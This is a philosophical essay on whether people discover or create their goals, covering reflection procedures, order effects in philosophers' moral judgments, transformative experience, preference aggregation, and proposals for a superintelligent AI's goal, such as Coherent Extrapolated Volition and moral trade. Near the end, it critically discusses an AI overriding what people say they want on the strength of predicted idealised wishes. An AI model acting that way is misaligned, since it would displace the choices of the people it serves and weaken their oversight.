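Perhaps Tom's present attitudes should decide which way of reflecting counts. He might trust whatever he would conclude after a month alone followed by long talks with his oldest friends. But he may be torn about how to reflect as well as about how to live. Telling him to use the method he favours would then be like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. This answer also assumes that his opinions about reflection can't be wrong, though all his other attitudes can be. If his favourite method led him to stop caring about his children, he would have good reason to doubt the method. Some people also favour terrible methods, such as a cult member who trusts only the leader's books.

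It is circular to say that the cult member would choose a better method if he were better informed, because we need to know how to idealise him before we can ask what his ideal self would choose. Requiring his ideal self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, because readers of the egoist novel approve of having read it, and a skilled brainwasher could make his victims grateful. If we instead had ten copies of Tom think for a thousand years while another ten checked every step, we would have to explain why we didn't use a hundred copies, or add a third group to check the second.

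### Living without a single answer

One of Carlsmith's two fallback replies is to hope that every reasonable procedure would lead Tom to roughly the same goals, so that we wouldn't have to choose between procedures. Such convergence is easier to believe of Tom alone than of Mara and Tom together, since every version of Tom starts with the same temperament and the same children. But the example of the egoist novel shows how a single book might prevent it.

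The other reply is to accept some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Similarly, Tom's possible ideal selves might disagree about music while nearly all agree that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks. Some answers would then be wrong for him, even if no single answer was right.

Carlsmith also doubts that people have to obey their ideal selves. One of his friends was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and whatever in him produced it. An ideal self also has no further ideal self to consult. If a woman who wants to do whatever she would do with full information gets that information, asking what she would do no longer guides her, because the answer is whatever she decides. Carlsmith concludes that people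 must partly create their goals, even before they have all the facts. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary.

Carlsmith seems right that somebody has to choose. But if Tom rejected every adviser whose advice he disliked, he couldn't learn from any of them. Carlsmith's position is more useful if Tom can sometimes accept unwelcome advice, and has a reason other than dislike when he rejects it.

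### How the order of arguments could matter

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how meeting the same considerations in a different order could lead someone to a different goal. Suppose Tom starts at 0, where positive numbers mean he leans towards the clinic and negative numbers mean he leans towards home. A week on the ward with Mara is worth +4, and a long conversation with his daughter is worth −4. Once his leaning reaches 3 in either direction, he gives opposing considerations half their usual weight.

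If he visits the ward first, he moves to +4. The conversation with his daughter then counts for only −2, and he ends at +2. If he talks to her first, he moves to −4, the visit then counts for only +2, and he ends at −2.

| Order | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, then daughter | +4 | +2 |
| Daughter, then ward | −4 | −2 |

A third result is possible if each consideration arrives in two halves worth 2 points each. If Tom alternates between the ward and his daughter, his total never gets past 2, so he never discounts anything and ends at 0. If both halves of the week on the ward come first, his total goes to 2, then 4, then 3, and ends at 2.

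What this means depends on why Tom discounts opposing considerations. If he just hates admitting he was wrong, he is reasoning badly, and an idealisation can correct that. He would then end at 0 in either order, and still have to choose. But discounting can also be part of caring about something. A woman who has been happily married for years gives less weight to the charms of other men than she did when she was single, and this doesn't show that she reasons badly. Frankfurt thought love largely consists of limits like these. If Tom's discounting is like hers, an idealisation that removed it would also remove something he cares about.

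In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor suggests a similar mechanism, in which people grow more attached to their principles each time they bring everything they know so far into balance. People who did this early would find it harder to change their views later, even if they had made no mistakes.

### Order effects among philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, although philosophers might be expected to resist such effects, at least on cases they know well. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) looked for conditions that would weaken the effect, using responses from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate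 degrees in other subjects.

In one set of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it, or by flipping a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Among people who read about the switch first, 24% gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first. Reading about the push first made the switch seem a full point worse on a seven-point scale, but the order changed ratings of the push by only about a third of a point.

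Schwitzgebel and Cushman found nothing that clearly reduced the effect of order. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order influenced them just as much. It also had no less influence on philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or on those who said they already had a stable opinion. When one of the cases involved dropping a person through a trapdoor, 26% of ethics specialists rated both acts the same in one order and 56% did in the other.

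These people were judging imaginary acts, not deciding how to live, and a minute and a half is not long to reflect. It is also unclear whether order affects people's general principles. In the first study, it seemed to change how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect: 62% accepted it in one order and 46% in the other. The second study found no clear difference (59% and 62%), though few of its philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones. The evidence shows that order can shift expert judgments for a few minutes, but not that two orders would lead the same person to different lasting values.

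Later results were also mixed. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a test of five other biases, in which moral philosophers were also biased, but in some cases less than laypeople. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Only the laypeople's answers clearly depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers he would save or the fisherman he would kill.

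Horvath pointed out that such biases matter even if our judgments tell us only about our own commitments, because they can prevent us from seeing them. This assumes that we already have those commitments, but perhaps many people have no settled view about the switch until they compare it with another case. One could test this by asking the same people again over several years, with the cases in different orders. If their answers kept returning to the same view, the order of the cases had probably been hiding a view they already held. If people tended to keep whichever view they formed first, the order had helped to create that view.

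### Open-minded and conservative reflection

If the order and setting of reflection can affect its conclusions, people have to decide how much to trust it. Gloor imagines reflecting in a comfortable house by a lake, with an AI adviser that answers questions and runs simulations. He could find out, for example, what he would value if he had read the same philosophers in a different order.

He then contrasts two ways of using the house. Someone who reflects conservatively arrives with convictions and protects them, perhaps using the adviser only to work out details. Someone who reflects open-mindedly tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. Most people fall in between, and Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for nearly everyone.

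Many intelligent and otherwise decent people in the past failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, which is a reason to be open-minded. But an open-minded person also has to make judgment calls from the start. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may influence her, and if she brings friends, she may want to please them. Since the outside world is on pause, nobody needs her help, so she may never feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to fighting poverty. She must also decide whether she would trust a version of herself with a greatly altered mind. Gloor asks why someone who can make these decisions well at the start can't also decide then to go on caring about her children.

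Reflection could also lead a person astray. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it. To them this might feel like being convinced by a moral argument, while everyone else would think something had gone wrong. A person who waits for the right answer to become obvious may also wait forever, because her choices may never stop feeling somewhat arbitrary.

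So Gloor recommends more open-minded reflection for people who don't yet know what they want or who suspect that they have missed important options. Someone with a settled goal risks losing it by reopening the question. A marathon runner can know that sprinters are just as fit and still not want to train like them. Similarly, Mara can see that Tom's way of life is defensible and still regard losing her goal as a real loss.

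The obvious worry is that slave owners had settled goals too. Gloor thinks people have good reason to form convictions early only if they understand the alternatives, ideally well enough to explain rival views as their supporters would. A cult member who has read only the leader's books wouldn't meet this requirement. But it does less to prevent cruel convictions than uninformed ones, since a well-read slave owner might have met it.

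### Experiences that change what a person values

People may be unable to learn some things without changing. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, asks the reader to imagine that Dracula offers to turn them into a vampire. A friend who has accepted says that he is very happy, and that nobody can understand the appeal beforehand. But the friend's happiness is poor evidence for accepting the offer, because the bite may have changed what he wants.

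Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches someone what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Paul argues that a couple who want to base this decision on what parenthood would be like for them can't know that in advance, and don't know what kind of people they would become.

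Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that a person who had learned enough in this way would already have had the transformative experience. That reply preserves her definition, but it also suggests that fewer prospective parents lack this knowledge than she implies. *Choosing to be changed* objects instead that people who decide by what an experience will be like neglect who they already are and what they owe to others. This objection would fit Tom's decision well, since he can know that he has responsibilities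 as a father without knowing how it would feel to leave.

People's ignorance of what parenthood is like wouldn't show that they create their goals, since they might be ignorant of goals they already have. The change in their values is harder to explain if they only discover their goals. Suppose a woman would love her child more than anything if she became a parent, but would treasure her freedom and never regret being childless if she didn't. Either way, she would later approve of the path she had taken, as the readers of the egoist novel do. Her contentment would therefore be weak evidence that she had wanted that life all along. It would also be hard to consult a fully informed version of her, who, as Sobel argued, would need to have lived both lives.

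### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

People usually become musicians or doctors over years rather than through a single decision, and they often work at caring about what they do. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. According to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the assumption that people simply decide to change and the change then happens by itself. Her main example is someone who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music.

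It isn't obvious what reason this student has for trying to love classical music. She presumably can't appeal to its value, because she doesn't yet see it, as Callard says in an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018). If she only wanted to impress her friends, she wouldn't be trying to love music for its own sake. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard answers that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one given in anticipation. She knows that her appreciation of music is defective and feels the need to improve it. She might promise herself a treat for staying awake through a concert, but she would give up the treats if they kept her from coming to love the music.

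Callard argues that Williams's account, which ties reasons to a person's present desires, can't explain what the student is doing, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying values one already has. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. Most real music students already enjoy some of the music, so Williams could say that they are developing a desire they have, since he allowed that imagination can create new desires. Callard's account is more plausible when people start with very little of the value they later acquire.

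Leon, who says he lives for his patients but may really live for admiration, could be an aspirant. Suppose he realises what his friends have seen in him and wishes he were the man he describes. He starts visiting the clinics when no journalists are there, and makes himself read the figures on how many patients can still see after a year. At first he is bored. His claim to live for his patients is still false, but he is trying to make it true. Unlike someone who only wants to look better, he would try to avoid praise for his new modesty if it began to distract him from the patients.

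Leon's case is partly discovery and partly creation. He discovers how much he wants admiration, and he works to create a concern that he does not yet fully have. Even though he is creating this concern, he can fail, for example by coming to love the feeling of being needed and mistaking it for concern.

### Which claims of error survive?

Suppose Tom's reflection could legitimately end in either going to the clinic or staying at home. In that case, people can still be wrong about what they care about, but some common accusations of error would be false.

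People can still be mistaken about what they care about now, even if their reflection could end in many different ways. Leon is wrong if he denies caring about admiration, and Alfred is wrong about his robot puppy.

A claim about what Tom would want on reflection can be true if it holds at every legitimate endpoint. Suppose he now wants the admiration of other musicians more than anything, but would give this up whether he ended up at the clinic or at home. We could then tell him that he is wrong to put admiration first, without knowing which life he would choose. Someone has to decide which endpoints are legitimate, though, and Carlsmith's argument suggests that they can't do this without relying on some values. This hardly matters in easy cases, since few people would count an endpoint as legitimate if Tom reached it because someone had drugged him.

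We can also criticise how someone acquired a goal. If a recruiter persuaded Tom to go to the clinic with invented survival figures, Tom was wrong about the clinic, and his wish to go doesn't show what he would want if he knew the truth. But the goal may still be right for him, because he might also have chosen it without being deceived.

Once a person has settled on a goal, they can still be wrong about what it involves. Perhaps being a good father became Tom's life goal only when he committed himself to it. He would still be mistaken if he thought it only meant paying for his children's education.

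However, Tom would sometimes be wrong to say that his earlier self was mistaken. Suppose he spends a year at the clinic, decides to stay, and says that he never cared most about being at home. If his earlier life fits his old goal well, and reflection could also have led him to choose home, then he has changed his goal and misremembers the old one. The same is true of the altruist who reads the novel and decides that he was an egoist all along, though he may be right that he is an egoist now.

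Tom could also be wrong to think that anyone with his character and knowledge would have made the same choice. Mara could correct him by describing the other life he might reasonably have chosen, and he could accept the correction without wanting to change his life.

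## What can idealised preferences decide if people's final goals stay different?

Mara and Tom can each accept that the other's life is reasonable and still have to settle some things together, such as which laws they should both live under. If enough reflection would bring everyone to the same final goals, people could use those goals as a shared standard. If it wouldn't, anyone building a standard from idealised preferences can either weigh people's wishes against each other or rely only on the wishes they share. Smith's 1994 theory ruled out both options, because it implied that nobody has any reasons at all unless people would converge.

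### Counting everyone's interests equally

Railton weighs people's differing interests against each other. In his theory, what is good for Tom is what a fully informed Tom would want for him, and this may differ from what is good for Mara. Morality concerns what someone would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Even if Mara and Tom want different lives, there can still be a fact about which law would serve the two of them best, just as there can be a best menu for guests with different tastes.

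Railton thinks that facts about what ought to be the case are a special kind of fact about how things are. When a roof collapses under snow, an engineer may say that the builders ought to have used thicker rafters. The engineer means only that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to hold that much snow. Similarly, for Railton, what people morally ought to do is what they would have to do to serve everyone's interests equally.

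Railton accepts that morality may give some people no reason to act, because he ties a person's reasons to that person's own desires. A man who cares only about his family may fully understand what would be best for everyone and have no reason to do it. If informed people's goals don't converge, Railton still has a standard for judging laws and customs, but he can't claim that every informed person would want to meet it.

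### What should we add up?

Railton deliberately left open how to combine people's interests, so that both utilitarians and followers of Kant could accept his definition. One way to make the definition precise is to adopt preference utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, counting everyone's equally. Gloor thinks this theory is useful and underrated, but he doubts that it exactly defines doing good for everyone.

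It is unclear what counts as a preference. Suppose Tom wants other musicians to admire him and also wants to stop caring about their admiration. If we count both wishes equally, we can't satisfy one without frustrating the other. If we count only the second, we adopt Frankfurt's view of which desires are really a person's own. Gloor sees no particular reason to expect careful thinkers to agree on how to weigh such wishes, even under ideal conditions.

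The theory also leaves open how many people there should be, so Mara and her colleague could both count everyone equally and still disagree about the fertility treatment. Gloor also asks whether we may create minds that would prefer constant misery to never having existed. Creating them would satisfy that preference, but most people would think it monstrous.

Finally, people may get what they want without benefiting, like Gloor's animal activist. Gloor therefore compares preference utilitarianism to contractualism, which looks for terms that people with different aims could accept. Railton could answer that he counts a person's interests, meaning what their informed self would want for them, rather than everything they want. But he would then need to separate wishes about a person's own good from their other wishes, which Sobel thought nobody had managed to do.

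These gaps matter much less to a government deciding whether to pay for mosquito nets than to someone designing a new kind of mind. Gloor grants that Railton refutes an extreme sceptic by showing that some answers about what is good for everyone are wrong.

### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

Even if we knew which preferences to count, we would have to compare their strength. Suppose a charity will pay for either Mara or Tom to take a month off, and we score each person's options based on which gambles they would accept. The month is worth 4 points on Mara's scale and 5 on Tom's, so the total is higher if Tom gets it. But we could double all of Mara's scores without changing how she ranks any option or gamble. The month would then be worth 8 points on her scale, and the total would be higher if she got it. We can't work out which scale to use from either person's own preferences.

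Yet we can clearly make some comparisons. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a man who donates five dollars towards a mosquito net because he believes, surely correctly, that he will lose far less than a child can expect to gain. A hedonist can explain this by comparing the two people's brain states. Someone who has only a separate ranking for each person will find it harder to explain.

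One way to compare people with different preferences, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, uses preferences about being other people. Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. Her ranking compares the two of them, but Laurence might rank the same possibilities differently. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same preferences about being other people. If his method needs this to be true, a theory that seemed not to require shared goals does require people to converge.

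Greaves and Lederman argue that Harsanyi was wrong about this, at least if being informed and rational doesn't include having particular goals. They also think that any version of his approach will go against people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unsettled, or require strange assumptions about how preferences determine well-being. They see more promise in other methods. Until one of those methods works, a preference utilitarian can be sure about the mosquito net but not about Mara and Tom's month off.

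### Acting only where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed relying on agreement instead. His essay is about what goal people should give an AI far more capable than they are, supposing they could give it any goal. He did not want the AI's programmers to settle moral questions for everyone else. He proposed that the AI predict what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agree.

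Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want in this sense. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. Working out someone's volition is harder when they would first have to learn a great deal or become kinder, and the AI should then be more cautious about acting on its prediction.

The AI might put a strong and settled wish of 10% of people ahead of a weak and confused wish of 60%. It would also need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to eat cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it all.

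In this example, humanity consists of Mara, Tom and Ruth, the utilitarian who wanted to fill a galaxy with ecstatic minds. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the last column is only a reasonable guess at what his rules imply.

| Proposal | Mara | Tom | Ruth | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End malaria | Strongly for | Strongly for | Strongly for | End it |
| Replace Earth's towns with computers running ecstatic minds | Against | Strongly against | For | Prevent it |
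| Make everyone work where they do most good | Weakly for | Strongly against | Weakly for, with doubts | Not impose it |
| Fill distant galaxies with ecstatic minds | Could go either way | No view | Strongly for | Wait |
| Make everyone live for music | Against | Against | Against | Leave each person to choose |

Mara's entry for the distant galaxies shows how the proposal deals with path dependence. If Mara would support Ruth after meeting the arguments in one order and oppose her after meeting them in another, the AI should not choose an order for her. Yudkowsky wants it to keep options open wherever it can't predict what people would decide. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the idea, an AI should stop a runaway machine from killing everyone, since nearly everybody would want that, but it should not interfere with people's choice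 of pizza toppings.

But holding back isn't always neutral. The stars in Ruth's galaxies keep burning while the AI waits, so by her standards each year of delay wastes energy. Staying out of a dispute also leaves the decision to whoever already has power over the matter. Mara and her colleague may never agree on whether to save ten children or help fifteen to be born, but someone has to spend the clinic's money this year.

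The proposal needs some convergence, but much less than Smith's theory does. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory to be found, and he wanted the project to fail visibly and safely if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict. Arbital suggests that if people's idealised wishes seem to agree on nothing at all, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to idealise them. That inference is plausible if the method implies that people don't even want to stay alive. But it is risky as a general rule, because designers could use it to dismiss any disagreement they didn't like, much as Smith once blamed deadlocks on arrogance.

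Agreement can also be dangerous for those outside it. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people turn out to be selfish even after idealisation, and vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls such a result a real possibility, but still refuses to write a list of rights into the AI because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. At most, he would let someone look at the predicted outcome and stop the whole project. On Arbital, he suggests using the idealised wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept the result. If it were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This might prevent the torture, but it would also give the contributors some of the special influence that his proposal was meant to deny them.

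Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on agreement within two days of writing them, because they could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. He came to think that a clear enough balance of wishes should be enough to rewrite the procedure entirely. Tom's strong objection to compulsory good works would then protect him only as long as the others kept the rule that gives it force.

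### Trading instead of agreeing

People who want different things can often both gain from an exchange. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to moral goals in the Forethought essay. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better as a result, and neither has changed their values.

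They think such trades could matter enormously in the far future. Suppose most people want a pleasant world of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies that humans can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it could hope for, because one galaxy is enough for the majority.

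It works much less well for Ruth and Omar, who both want to use every galaxy. In the invented figures from before, Ruth values a galaxy full of ecstasy at 50 and one full of contentment at 10. If they split a galaxy in half, she gets 25 + 5 = 30, which is 60% of what she would get if it were all ecstasy. Omar values contentment at 10 and ecstasy at 2, so he gets 5 + 1 = 6, which is 60% of what he would get if it were all contentment. Tossing a coin for the whole galaxy would give each of them the same value on average.

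They could do better by finding an experience that both rate highly. If Ruth valued a galaxy full of it at 40 and Omar at 9, they would get 80% and 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. They suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create beings who are both blissful and wise, but doubt that a good hybrid will usually exist when each side has a very specific ideal and always wants more of it. People with similar values may have less to trade than people with different ones. Two people who both care about worship but serve different gods can't build one temple that satisfies them both, but either might easily strike a deal with an environmentalist.

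The most serious danger is that people will make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Even if he pays, he may wish she had never been there. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, but they think even a few people carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, if bad things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce.

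A calculation based on a note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how a small minority might control a bargain. In the example, people negotiate, and if they reach no agreement, a lottery makes one person dictator. As dictator, 99% of people would create a world worth 1 to everyone, while the other 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For the 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% everything in return for an outcome worth at least 0 to themselves. The 1% need not be bluffing, since they may really want the hell. The example is extreme, but it shows that a bargain can depend as much on what happens without a deal as on what people want.

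Trade requires less agreement than Yudkowsky's proposal does. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could lead to a future nearly as good as possible by the correct moral view even if only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, reached that view and wanted to act on it. If there is no correct view, trade can still help people get more of what they want. But it helps only those who have something to offer or someone to bargain for them. A few people who care about conscious computer programs could pay the rest to treat those programs well. They could not do so if a small group held all the power, or if the majority had already banned what they wanted to buy.

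### Planning for disagreement that lasts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, think it is a mistake to rely so heavily on what people would eventually agree about. They criticise the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would settle on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They propose to drop the axiom and see what theory of AI safety and ethics follows. They ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

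Leibo and colleagues argue that people with different goals have always lived together mainly through conventions and institutions. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic laws, and members of rival parties pass legislation without adopting each other's values. People may accept a court's ruling because they respect the court, expect the police to enforce the ruling, benefit from the system or are just used to it. Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a patchwork quilt, in which stitching holds different patches together.

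For AI, they recommend systems that know a lot about their situation, follow norms that each community helps set, keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one. An assistant that helps write comedy could then make a joke that would be out of place in technical support. Tom's town and Mara's clinic could want different behaviour from the same system, and the designers wouldn't have to decide which of them was right.

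Leibo and colleagues support their approach by noting that many disagreements have survived more education, more information and more time to think. This is weak evidence about whether people would still disagree in ideal conditions, which nobody has ever been in. It is much better evidence about the people whom laws and AI systems will have to serve in the coming decades, who won't be in ideal conditions either. Their approach requires only that we don't count on disagreement ending, not that it lasts forever.

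They are less fair to Yudkowsky, whose proposal they give as an example of the axiom. He did not expect everyone to agree, and he wanted the AI to hold back where people disagreed. Their objection applies better to another part of his plan, in which an AI could override what people say they want because it predicts that they would later want something else. Someone who doubts that idealised wishes are truer than present ones has good reason to resist that.

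Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist, because researchers can study rigorously which institutions keep conflict under control. But institutions can keep the peace and still be terrible for some people. The slave owners in *Huckleberry Finn* had courts and customs for settling disputes among themselves, and Jim had no say in them. Leibo and colleagues can reply that societies also defend some basic norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, and that people can invent better ones. But to call a norm that includes Jim better, they have to decide who belongs among the people trying to live together, and they can't appeal to what the slave owners would have accepted after enough thought.
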